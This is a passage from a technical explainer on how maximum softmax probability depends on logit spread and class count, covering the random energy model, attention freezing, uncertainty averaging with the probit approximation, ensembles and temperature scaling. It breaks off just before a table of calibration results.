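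The recovery happens because the MSP depends on the size of d, not its sign. If d is equally likely to be −7 or 13, its mean is still 3, but the MSP is above 0.999 either way. At −7, the classifier is confident in class 2. At s = 10, d is negative 38% of the time, and most of those wrong answers come with high confidence.

Such reversals are very rare at first, which is why the fall comes before the recovery. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) studies Gaussian noise in a language model's choice of the next token. For two candidates whose logits differ by Δ, it gives the probability that noise puts the lower one on top as Φ(−Δ/(√2·σ)) and shows that this is at most ½e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)). With Δ = 3 and s = √2·σ, the probability is 0.13% at s = 1, where the bound is 0.6%, and 16% at s = 3.

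An exact formula shows the two effects competing. When a normal distribution widens, the average of any smooth function changes, per unit of variance, by half the function's average curvature. The curve logistic(|d|) bends downwards everywhere except at d = 0, where it has a V-shaped corner and its slope jumps from −¼ to +¼. That corner acts as upward curvature concentrated at a single point. With p for the MSP and f(0) for the probability density of d at zero, the result is

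dE[MSP]/d(s²) = ¼ f(0) − ½ E[ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ]

The first term is the gain from pairs that cross a tie, after which confidence in the other class rises. The second is the loss from concavity. With a mean of 3, f(0) is only 0.004 at s = 1, so the loss is larger. At s = 3, f(0) is 0.081, and the gain is slightly larger than the loss.

If the mean is not zero, f(0) vanishes as s approaches zero but the loss does not, so the expected MSP always falls at first as s increases from zero. The fall can be tiny. With a mean of 0.5, the expected MSP drops by about 0.001 before it starts to recover. The fall disappears only when the two logits have exactly equal means.

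None of this contradicts the rule that stretching logits raises the MSP. Stretching multiplies the mean of d as well as its standard deviation. Starting from a mean of 3 and s = 1, where the expected MSP is 0.931, doubling every logit gives a mean of 6 and s = 2 and raises it to 0.986. Doubling s alone lowers it to 0.895. (A further contrast is with methods that average the probabilities before taking the maximum, where uncertainty about the logits lowers the top probability, as *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) notes.)

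The table also shows when the confidence is justified. Suppose the two classes are equally common and d has mean 3 when class 1 is right and mean −3 when class 2 is right, with the same s. The ratio of the two normal densities at a given d gives the true odds in favour of class 1, e^(6d/s²), while the softmax gives odds of e^d. The two agree only when s² = 6, or s = 2.45. The classifier is then calibrated, with accuracy and expected MSP both at 0.890. It is underconfident when s is smaller and overconfident when s is larger. At s = 10, the true odds are e^(0.06d), so at d = 10 the true probability of class 1 is only 0.646, while the softmax gives 0.99995.

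## Many classes: how expected confidence depends on spread and class count

With K classes, the Gaussian model draws every logit independently from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected MSP rises steadily with σ from 1/K towards 1 for any K, but its value at a given σ depends heavily on K. At σ = 2, it is 0.83 with two classes, 0.53 with ten and 0.11 with a thousand.

The two-class proof that expected MSP rises steadily with σ also works for many classes. If each logit is σ times a standard normal draw, raising σ widens the gaps between the logits in every set of draws. This raises the MSP of each set, so the average MSP rises too.

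### Small spreads

When σ is small, e^z is close to 1 + z, and each softmax probability is approximately (1 + z_k − z̄)/K, where z̄ is the mean of the K logits. The mean z̄ is zero on average. The largest logit averages σ·m_K, where m_K, the expected maximum, is the average of the largest of K independent standard normal draws. Hence

E[MSP] ≈ (1 + σ·m_K)/K

The expected maximum is 0.564 for two classes, which gives the earlier ½ + 0.282σ. It grows slowly with the number of classes, to 1.539 for ten, 3.241 for a thousand and 4.384 for 100,000.

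This approximation is always too high with two classes, but it can be much too low with more, because it is linear and doesn't capture the exponential growth of the top class's share. At σ = 1, it gives 0.254 for ten classes, where the exact value is 0.320, and 0.004 for a thousand classes, where the exact value is 0.017.

For many classes and moderate σ, treating the sum in the softmax denominator as nearly constant gives a better approximation. Each exponentiated logit averages e^(σ²/2), so the sum is close to K·e^(σ²/2). The top logit contributes roughly e^(σ·m_K), so the MSP is about e^(σ·m_K − σ²/2)/K, or 0.016 for a thousand classes at σ = 1. The approximation becomes inaccurate once the top logit's contribution is a sizeable part of the sum.

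### Large spreads and near-ties

For large σ, most sets of logits have one logit well above the rest, and the shortfall 1 − MSP comes almost entirely from sets whose top two logits are nearly tied. A third logit is rarely close enough to matter, so the MSP is approximately logistic(top-two gap). As with two classes, the average shortfall is ln 2 times the gap's probability density at zero.

In units of σ, that density is

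K(K−1) ∫ φ(x)² Φ(x)^(K−2) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. There are K(K−1) ways to choose a leader and a runner-up. The factor φ(x)² is the density for both of them to lie at x, and Φ(x)^(K−2) is the chance that all the others lie below.

This integral turns out to equal m_K. The largest of K draws has density Kφ(x)Φ(x)^(K−1), so

m_K = ∫ x·Kφ(x)Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

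Since xφ(x) is minus the derivative of φ(x), integration by parts moves the derivative onto Φ(x)^(K−1), which becomes (K−1)φ(x)Φ(x)^(K−2). The result is the integral above. Dividing by σ to return to the original units gives

E[MSP] ≈ 1 − ln 2·m_K/σ

m_K determines both how fast confidence rises at first and how slowly it later approaches certainty. To reach an expected MSP of 0.9, σ must be about 6.9 times m_K, or about 10.7 for ten classes, 22 for a thousand and 30 for 100,000.

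Numerical integration of the model gives these values:

| Classes | m_K | Expected MSP, σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 4.384 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

At σ = 10, the large-σ formula gives 0.89, 0.78 and 0.70, close to the exact values. At σ = 5 it is still accurate for ten classes, but for 100,000 it gives 0.39 instead of 0.35, because several logits are often close to the largest one.

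If every pair of logits has the same correlation ρ, each logit is the sum of a part that all classes share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels in the softmax, and the remaining part has a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ), which replaces σ in every formula here. With a thousand classes, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.75, the effective spread is 5, so the expected MSP is 0.54 instead of 0.77.

### The random energy model

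For large K, a model from physics gives a sharper description. In 1980 Bernard Derrida introduced the random energy model, a simplified disordered material with a huge number of possible states, each with an independent Gaussian energy. The probabilities of the states are the softmax of their negative energies divided by the temperature. If the states are classes and these scaled negative energies are logits, this is the Gaussian model above, and cooling the material is the same as raising σ.

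Derrida found that the material "freezes" at a particular temperature. For a softmax, the corresponding spread is

σ_c = √(2 ln K)

The threshold arises because logits further above the mean are rarer but contribute more to the softmax's sum. Roughly K·e^(−x²/2) classes have a logit near σx, and each contributes e^(σx). The product is largest at x = σ. But the largest of K standard normal draws lies near √(2 ln K), so hardly any classes lie beyond that point.

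If σ is below σ_c, the peak at x = σ lies where there are many classes, and they share the probability. With 100,000 classes and σ = 2, most of the sum comes from the thousands of classes with logits around 4. If σ is above σ_c, the peak lies beyond the largest logit, and most of the sum comes from the few classes with the largest logits.

*Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates Derrida's result for a sum of Gaussian exponentials, with the same threshold. Below σ_c, the average of the exponentiated logits matches its expected value, e^(σ²/2), on a logarithmic scale. Above σ_c, the average falls short on that scale, because the expected value then depends on logits so large that K draws almost never produce them.

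The usual measure of freezing is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the softmax pick the same class. As K grows, the expected sum tends to zero when σ is below σ_c and to 1 − σ_c/σ when σ is above it.

Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, derives the second limit by looking closely at the top of the range. Write r for σ_c/σ, which is less than 1 above the threshold. Going down from the largest logits, the number of classes per unit of logit grows exponentially at rate r. A class's probability depends on its own logit and on the sum of all the other exponentials, so this exponential law for logits can be converted into one for probabilities. After fixing the constant so that the probabilities add to 1, the expected number of classes per unit of probability w is

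w^(−r−1) (1−w)^(r−1) / (Γ(r)Γ(1−r))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Multiplying by w² and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1 − r.

No squared probability exceeds the MSP times the probability itself, so the sum of squares is at most the MSP. It is also at least the square of the MSP. In the limit of many classes, therefore,

1 − σ_c/σ ≤ E[MSP] ≤ √(1 − σ_c/σ)

At twice the threshold, the expected MSP lies between 0.50 and 0.71.

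The same density gives the chance that one class has more than half the probability. Monthus and Garel, in *Freezing transition of the random bond RNA model*, note that above one half the density of all the weights coincides with that of the largest weight, since two weights cannot both exceed one half. Integrating the random energy model's density from ½ to 1 therefore gives the chance that the MSP exceeds 0.5, which is sin(πr)/(πr). At twice the threshold this is 64%, so more than a third of inputs have no majority class. The chance that the MSP exceeds 0.9 is smaller by a factor of 9^r, which makes it 21% at the same spread.

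| Classes | σ_c | Limiting lower bound at σ = 5 | At σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 4.80 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

A spread of 3 is thus above the threshold for ten classes but below it for a thousand. Comparing the logit spreads of two classifiers with different numbers of classes does not show which is more confident.

The exact values in the earlier table all exceed these lower bounds. The gap is wide for 100,000 classes at σ = 5, just above the threshold, where the bound is 0.04 and the exact expected MSP is 0.35. The transition is sharp only for infinitely many classes, and at realistic class counts confidence starts to rise well below σ_c. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, place the start of this rise near half the threshold, where the fluctuations of the softmax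 denominator stop being Gaussian. For a thousand classes, half the threshold is σ = 1.86, and by σ = 2 the expected MSP is 0.11, about a hundred times the uniform value of 0.001.

### Where the model entered the study of classifiers

In 2019, Fort and Ganguli applied the random energy model to neural-network classifiers to explain the shape of the "loss landscape", the training error as a function of the network's weights. Earlier experiments had found that this landscape curves steeply in only about as many directions as there are classes, and that the gradient, the direction of steepest change, lies mostly within those directions. The experiments had also found that the steepest curvature rises and then falls during training, and that training can succeed even when restricted to a random low-dimensional slice of the possible weights, provided the slice passes through a region of unusually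 high positive curvature.

Their model reproduces all four findings from three ingredients. The logits respond almost linearly to small changes in the weights. The gradients of any one class's logit point in similar directions for different inputs. And the class probabilities "freeze" as training proceeds, an effect that the Gaussian logits supply through a growing σ. (Fort and Ganguli give the role of inverse temperature to the variance σ², but stretching the logits multiplies σ, so it properly belongs to σ.)

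They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the variance of the logits across the ten classes, averaged over images, grew during training. It also grew in an untrained network when they scaled up its random weights. On a three-class subset of CIFAR-10, the trained network's probabilities moved from the middle of the triangle of possible values to its corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. The Gaussian model's probabilities moved the same way when they raised σ.

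Their main simulation used 300 inputs and 1,000 weights, and its highest probability averaged 0.94. For its ten classes and σ = 15, the large-σ formula gives 1 − 0.693 × 1.539/15 = 0.93. The two figures are compatible, since an average over 300 simulated inputs has a standard error of about 0.007. To reproduce the rise and fall of the steepest curvature, they swept σ from 0.001 to 100, and over that range the expected MSP rises from barely above 0.1 to about 0.99.

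This is good evidence that the spread grows, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because a growing variance across classes does not show that the logits are Gaussian or independent. For example, with ten classes, one logit 15 above nine equal ones gives a standard deviation of 4.5 and an MSP above 0.99999. Independent Gaussian logits with the same typical spread have an expected MSP below 0.8.

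### More items in the same softmax

A classifier usually has a fixed set of classes, and training can adjust its logits to suit the number of classes. In a language model's attention step, the number of items in the softmax changes from one input to the next. Recent work applies the freezing transition mostly to attention.

Giorlandino and Goldt treat each row of attention weights in an untrained network as a random energy model. Below the threshold, each piece of text averages over all the others, and after many layers their representations become indistinguishable. Above it, each piece attends to only a few others, determined by the random initial weights. When they trained a one-layer network on short stories, it learned if the initial weights were small, but if they were above the threshold it stayed stuck in its random initial attention pattern. They recommend starting below the threshold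 and adding connections that carry each piece's own representation past the attention step. Their threshold rises by a factor of 1/√(1−ρ) when the pieces of text have similarity ρ, which matches the rule for equally correlated logits.

If the logits stay within fixed limits, adding items must eventually flatten the softmax, however the logits are distributed. Veličković and colleagues, whose upper bound of e^δ/K for logits with range δ appeared above, also prove a lower bound of e^(−δ)/K, so every probability shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/K. They show that this applies to every attention head in a standard language model with a finite vocabulary, because a finite set of possible inputs keeps the logits bounded however long the text is.

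They demonstrated the effect by training a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at the training sizes but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. Lowering the temperature when attention became too even helped only modestly. With that correction, accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 82.1% on 256 (against 81.3% without it) and 14.0% on 16,384.

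Gaussian logits are unbounded, but the largest of K logits grows only like σ√(2 ln K). At a fixed σ, this is too slow to offset the added classes, so confidence falls as K increases, as the columns of the first table show. To hold confidence steady, σ has to grow roughly in proportion to √(ln K).

Other arrangements of logits need a different rate. If one logit leads K − 1 equal ones by a fixed margin, the earlier formula implies that the stretch β must grow like ln K itself. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find the same logarithmic rate in a simplified model of attention, and use it to justify the rescaling in some long-context systems, including Qwen's. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study n items placed at random on a sphere in d dimensions and scored by how closely they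 align with a fixed direction. As n grows, more items score close to the maximum, and the stretch needed to pick out a few grows as n^(2/(d−1)). Bruno and colleagues attribute the different rates to the geometry of the competing scores, and see no conflict between the models.

### Where trained networks depart from the model

The independent Gaussian model describes an untrained network fairly well. Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (*Speeding Up Entmax*, 2021) tested the logits of an untrained translation model and found no significant departure from a normal distribution, whatever the input text. For a vocabulary of 10,000 items, their formula for the spread gives a σ of about 0.31, far below the threshold of 4.29, so the network starts out with its probability spread over nearly the whole vocabulary.

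Training raises some logits well above the rest. *Top-nσ* (2024) reports that in language models the logits of most tokens (the fragments of text the model chooses between) follow a Gaussian distribution, but a separate, informative group lies above it. The Gaussian part usually holds a negligible share of the probability. A statistical model that treats every class alike therefore fits most of the logits but not the few that determine the MSP.

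How high must one logit be to stand out? Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, answer this for a related task, in which a softmax has to find the one item that determines the label of a large collection, such as the single diagnostic patch in a tissue sample. They plant one item with a raised score among Gaussian ones. In the limit of many items, the planted item takes either all of the softmax's weight or none. Translated into logits, it wins if its logit h satisfies

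h > ln K + σ²/2 when σ is below σ_c
h > σ·σ_c when σ is above σ_c

With a thousand classes and background logits of standard deviation 2, h must exceed 8.9. A class with a logit of 12 gets a probability of about 0.96, while the background alone has an expected MSP of 0.11. Raising that one logit from zero to 12 increases the overall standard deviation only from 2 to about 2.04. So in a trained classifier with many classes, the values of one or two logits can affect the MSP far more than the spread of the rest.

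The logits of related classes also tend to rise and fall together. A photograph of a terrier raises the logits of many dog breeds at once, and a single correlation ρ can't describe that pattern. Physicists have studied versions of the random energy model with grouped states, and *Localization and free energy asymptotics in disordered statistical mechanics* (2019) notes that such models can have any number of separate transitions.

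A classifier's softmax can therefore concentrate on one group of classes without concentrating on a single class. Suppose a thousand classes fall into 100 groups of ten, and each logit is the sum of a group part with standard deviation 6 and an individual part with standard deviation 1. The group standard deviation is well above the threshold for 100 groups (3.03), but the individual one is below the threshold for ten classes (2.15). The softmax usually gives most of its probability to one group but spreads it across the ten members, so the expected MSP is roughly a quarter. Independent logits with the same total variance would give about 0.61.

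## When the spread is uncertainty about the logits

Logit variance can lower confidence when it represents uncertainty about a single input's logits, because researchers average the class probabilities over the possible logits before taking the largest. The expected maximum softmax probability (MSP) instead takes the largest probability for each draw of the logits and then averages these maxima.

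The uncertainty usually comes from the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so it produces a distribution of possible logits for a single photograph. An ensemble approximates this distribution with the logits of several separately trained networks.

### Averaging before or after taking the maximum

Suppose one network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. Their MSPs are 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the top probability is only 0.55.

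Averaging first can never give the larger number. In any draw of the logits, the probability p_k of class k is at most the largest probability in that draw. Averaging both sides over all draws preserves the inequality, and it holds for every class, including the one with the highest average. Hence

max_k E[p_k] ≤ E[max_k p_k]

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. The two sides are equal only if the same class has the top probability, or ties for it, in every draw.

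The gap between the expected MSP and the largest averaged probability can approach its maximum. If two independent logits have equal mean and standard deviation σ, their difference d and its negative −d are equally likely. Since logistic(−d) = 1 − logistic(d), the averaged probability of each class is ½ for every σ, while the expected MSP tends to 1 as σ grows. With K such logits, each averaged probability is 1/K. For a thousand classes and σ = 10, each averaged probability is 0.001, while the expected MSP is 0.77.

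If d has mean 3 and standard deviation s, as in the earlier unequal-means example, the two calculations start together and then separate:

| s | Expected MSP | Averaged probability of class 1 | Probit approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.870 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.804 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

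At s = 3, the confidence is 0.953 if we ignore the noise, 0.890 if we average the MSP, and 0.806 if we average the probabilities. The last two differ only because d is negative in 16% of draws. Those draws favour class 2, so their MSP is the probability of class 2, which is higher than the class 1 probability that goes into the 0.806.

When d has a positive mean, the averaged probability keeps falling as s grows. Its change again depends on average curvature. The logistic function bends downwards above zero and equally sharply upwards below it, and d is more likely to be near any positive value than near the matching negative one, so the average curvature is negative. For large s, almost every draw gives one class a probability near 1, so the averaged probability approaches the share of draws that favour class 1.

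### The probit approximation

The average of logistic(d) over a normal distribution has no closed form, but a standard approximation is

E[logistic(d)] ≈ logistic(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

where m is the mean of d. The derivation swaps the logistic function for the normal cumulative distribution function Φ and then swaps back:

1. Choose λ so that Φ(λx) has the same slope as logistic(x) at zero. The slopes are λ/√(2π) and ¼, so λ² = π/8.
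2. Φ(λd) is the chance that an independent standard normal variable Z falls below λd. Since Z − λd is itself normal, the average of Φ(λd) is exactly Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²s²)).
3. Replace Φ(λx) by logistic(x) again, with x = m/√(1 + λ²s²).

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* notes that the last swap improves the accuracy in practice, even though computers can evaluate Φ easily. For m = s = 3, stopping at Φ gives 0.811 and swapping back gives 0.804, while the exact value is 0.806.

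Daunizeau derives the same form by matching the variance of a logistic distribution to that of a normal one. This replaces the constant π/8 ≈ 0.393 with 3/π² ≈ 0.304, which shrinks the logit too little and gives 0.825 in the same example. With a constant of 0.368, fitted to simulations, the relative error stayed below 2% for means between −10 and 10 and variances up to 256.

The denominator √(1 + πs²/8) acts as a temperature above 1. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls its reciprocal an "uncertainty moderation term".

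Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, use the formula to find unreliable pixels. They start from SAM2, a model that outlines an object in a picture after a few clicks but gives only one confidence score for the whole outline. Their version computes a mean and a variance for each pixel's logit, applies the probit formula, and reports the entropy of the resulting probability as the pixel's uncertainty. They prove that this entropy rises with the logit variance, unless the mean logit is zero, when it stays constant. The entropy rises because more variance shrinks the scaled logit towards zero, which brings the probability closer to ½. Their proof covers only the approximation, but the curvature argument above gives the same result for the exact average when the logit is Gaussian.

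Zhou and colleagues simplify the variance by leaving out two of its three terms, which makes it two to three times too small. This can change the order of the pixels, although they argue that a constant factor doesn't. A pixel with mean 3 and variance 9 has a scaled logit of 1.41, so it is less uncertain than a pixel with mean 1 and no variance. Tripling both variances lowers the first pixel's scaled logit to 0.88 and reverses the order. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice, since the uncertainties had a correlation above 0.90 with those from 100 random samples. Across 23 datasets unlike the training data, a wrongly labelled pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one 81% of the time, on average. That result also depends on training with deliberately distorted images, which lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve from 0.102 to 0.092.

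### More than two classes

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, extend the formula to K classes, building on Daunizeau's derivation. Because 1/logistic(x) = 1 + e^(−x), each softmax probability can be written in terms of pairwise comparisons:

p_k = 1 / (2 − K + Σ_{i≠k} 1/logistic(z_k − z_i))

The "mean-field" step replaces each logistic term by its average, as if the comparisons could be averaged one at a time. The probit formula then supplies those averages. In the simplest version, only the uncertainty of class k's own logit counts. If the logits have means μ_k and standard deviations σ_k, the result is

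E[p_k] ≈ softmax_k(μ / √(1 + πσ_k²/8))

after which the K values need rescaling to add to 1. This is temperature scaling with a different temperature for every input and every class. The other two versions add the variance of the competing logit, and then its covariance with z_k as well.

The simplest version can be noticeably overconfident. If two independent logits each have a variance of 4.5 and their means differ by 3, it gives a probability of 0.859, while the exact value is 0.806. Including both variances gives 0.804, which is again close to the exact value.

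All three versions fail if the means are equal but the variances are not. Suppose a thousand classes all have a mean logit of zero, and 999 of the logits are known exactly while the last has a standard deviation of 10. Without that uncertainty, every class would have a probability of 0.001. With the uncertainty, the last logit exceeds ln 999 ≈ 6.9 in about a quarter of draws and then takes more than half the probability, so its averaged probability is about 0.25. The mean-field formulas still give 0.001, because they only shrink differences between means, and these means are equal. So uncertainty about a logit can raise the top probability when there are more than two classes, even if we average the probabilities first.

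In other cases the shrinking is useful. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* considers inputs increasingly far from the training data. In its model, the variance of the logits grows with the square of the distance, while the mean logits grow at most linearly with distance. The scaled logits therefore stay bounded, and the top probability stays below a limit that is less than 1.

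### Replacing the softmax

A more direct approach is to average the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately. The average of e^(z_k) is e^(μ_k + σ_k²/2), so this gives a softmax of μ_k + σ_k²/2. But if every class has the same variance, the σ_k²/2 terms cancel and leave the softmax of the means, as if there were no uncertainty.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* avoids this by replacing each exponential with Φ(z_k) or logistic(z_k), then dividing by the sum as before. With Φ, the exact average of each term is Φ(μ_k/√(1 + σ_k²)). Dividing these averages by their sum gives approximate probabilities, which are exact if the sum of the terms is the same in every draw. The method needs no random sampling, whereas drawing a thousand sets of logits adds about 7% to the running time of ResNet-50, a standard image network.

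On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the closed-form probabilities were at least as well calibrated as sampled ones. The logistic version had an ECE of 0.0101, against 0.0153 with a thousand samples. The Φ version had an ECE of 0.0114, against 0.0118 with sampling. The logistic version's advantage probably comes from approximation error that happened to offset some miscalibration, since a thousand samples should already come very close to the true average.

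Accuracy did not fall either. The paper tested a vision transformer (another type of image network) with three ways of obtaining Gaussian logits. Accuracy was 80.5% to 80.7% with Φ and 78.7% to 80.1% with the logistic function, compared with 78.6% to 79.6% for the softmax. However, the networks using Φ or the logistic function were also trained with a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. That loss improved the networks even without Gaussian logits, so the gains can't all be due to better handling of uncertainty.

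### What averaging does to calibration

Averaging over models helps calibration if each model is overconfident, and can harm it otherwise. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses the inequality above to show that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble is underconfident.

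For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and two networks rely on independent clues. Each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. They agree on 68% of inputs, and are right on 94% of those (0.64/0.68), but averaging their probabilities gives only 0.8.

Rahaman and Thiery's *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) shows that, with two classes, the loss of confidence grows with the squared differences between the members' probabilities. The paper also tests networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, averaging over such networks with randomly disabled units raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.091. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports a milder case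 in El Niño forecasts, where the ensembles were still well calibrated but had a higher ECE than almost all their members.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities and then fitting a single temperature to the result. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE compared with an ordinary ensemble. Calibrating each member beforehand does not solve the problem, because averaging still lowers confidence.

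### What a single forward pass leaves out

A single ordinary forward pass gives one set of logits for an input and no estimate of their uncertainty. Logits of (3, 0) give an MSP of 0.953 whatever the value of s, the standard deviation of the difference between the two logits. Averaging the probability over that uncertainty gives 0.953 when s is 0 but 0.616 when s is 10. Temperature scaling can't distinguish these cases, because at any fixed temperature two inputs with the same logits get the same probabilities.

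If the network doesn't output variances and there is no ensemble, the Laplace approximation can provide them. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with more variance in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) compares three ways of making predictions from this distribution. Using only the mean weights requires the least computation but ignores the uncertainty in the weights. Averaging predictions over many sampled sets of weights converges to the true average but requires a separate prediction for each set. Treating the logits as linear in the weights gives the logits a Gaussian distribution, which the probit formula converts into probabilities.

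Lu and colleagues reduce the computation further by treating every layer except the last as fixed. The logits are then exactly linear in the uncertain weights, and one forward pass supplies all the features needed to calculate the logits' variance. But the calculation also needs a covariance matrix for the last layer's weights, computed in advance from the training data.

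## What sets the spread in trained networks, and how much is right

Training usually leaves a network's logits further apart than its accuracy justifies. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, spreading the logits further keeps lowering the training loss. The right spread, however, depends on how often the network is right on new inputs. Engineers can limit the spread during training or correct it afterward, but most of these fixes work only on data similar to the data used to tune them.

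### How much spread is justified

Suppose the true class's logit has a mean μ above zero, every other logit has mean zero, and all K logits are independent and normal with the same variance σ². If class k is the true one, the probability density of the whole set of logits is proportional to

e^(−(z_k − μ)²/(2σ²)) × Π_(j≠k) e^(−z_j²/(2σ²))

Expanding the first square gives e^(μz_k/σ²) times factors that are the same whichever class is true. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

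P(class k | logits) = e^(μz_k/σ²) / Σ_j e^(μz_j/σ²)

This is the softmax of the logits multiplied by μ/σ². The raw logits are therefore calibrated only when μ = σ². Otherwise, dividing them by a temperature of T = σ²/μ calibrates them, whatever the number of classes. The earlier calibrated two-class example, where d had mean ±3 and variance 6, is the case μ = σ² = 3.

With two classes, μ = 2 and σ = 2, the classifier is right with probability Φ(2/(2√2)), or 76.0%, but its mean MSP is 85.9%. The formula gives T = 2, which halves every logit and lowers the mean MSP to 76.0%. Halving the difference between two logits takes the square root of the odds, so the raw confidence is too high at every level. Predictions with a raw MSP of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, are right 75% of the time, and those with a raw MSP of 0.99 are right about 91% of the time.

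After division by T, the true class's mean lead is (μ/σ)² and the standard deviation of each logit is μ/σ. The accuracy also depends only on μ/σ and K, which gives the justified spread for each level of accuracy:

| μ/σ | Calibrated lead | Calibrated standard deviation | Accuracy, 2 classes | Accuracy, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 76.0% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 92.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 98.3% | 90.2% |

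For a given number of classes K, a more accurate classifier should have wider logits. If μ is zero, the logits contain no information about the class, so the right temperature is infinite and every class should get a probability of 1/K.

In a real network, the true class's logit may have a different variance from the others. The squared terms then no longer cancel, and no single temperature gives the exact probabilities. A single temperature also fails when inputs differ in difficulty. With σ = 2, for example, clear photographs with μ = 4 need a temperature of 1, while blurred ones with μ = 1 need a temperature of 4.

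### Why training overshoots

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the true class already has the top logit, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 raises its probability and lowers the loss. With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the loss is 0.408. Doubling these logits reduces the loss to 0.143, and multiplying the original logits by five reduces it to 0.007, although the predicted class stays the same.

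A mistake has the opposite effect. If the second class is correct, the loss on the same logits rises from 1.41 to 2.14 and then to 5.01. Over a whole dataset, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the stretch β is the average of

Σ_k p_k z_k − z_true

where z_true is the true class's logit. On data that include mistakes, the positive and negative terms can balance at a finite β. On a training set that the network classifies perfectly, the true class always has the top logit, so every term is negative (barring exact ties) and the loss has no minimum. New data would usually include some mistakes, but they play no part in the training loss.

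*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for networks whose outputs respond almost linearly to changes in their weights. If such a network can classify all its training data correctly, its logits grow indefinitely, though in practice training stops after a set number of steps. In Fort and Ganguli's measurements, described earlier, the logit variance grew during training. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the average length of the logit vector grew as a network learned CIFAR-10. It also grew for photographs of house numbers, which were not among the training classes.

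The extra length of the logits has to come from the weights. Ignoring biases, the logits double if either the last layer's weights or the features it receives double, and earlier layers can lengthen those features. In a network with no biases or normalisation steps, whose layers only take weighted sums and replace negative values with zero, multiplying every weight in L layers by a positive number c multiplies the logits by c^L. With 20 layers, a 5% increase in every weight makes the logits about 2.65 times as large.

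Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this growth. Agarwala and colleagues prove that a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values gives the logits a stable resting point. A one-number version shows where that point lies. Suppose every training example in a two-class problem has the correct logit ahead by β, and the training objective is the cross-entropy plus a penalty of λβ²/2. The objective is lowest where

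1/(1 + e^β) = λβ

This gives β = 1.63 and an MSP of 0.836 for λ = 0.1, and β = 5.24 and an MSP of 0.995 for λ = 0.001. The equation doesn't include accuracy on new inputs, so a penalty can stop the growth at a point where the MSP doesn't match that accuracy.

Evidence from real networks fits this account but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues found that calibration on CIFAR-100 worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and improved as they increased weight decay, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, though they say they cannot claim causality. They also trained a 110-layer network whose test cross-entropy got worse late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more mistakes.

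### Fitting a temperature after training

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out examples, without changing the weights. On average, the true probabilities give the lowest possible cross-entropy, so in the Gaussian model, with enough held-out data, the procedure finds T = σ²/μ without measuring μ or σ.

Guo and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2017, as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, an older method that also adds a constant to the logit. They found it surprisingly effective on most datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective correction after training, but newer results show some room for improvement. Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Bounding*, compared several corrections over ten runs each. The table gives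 the ECE in percent:

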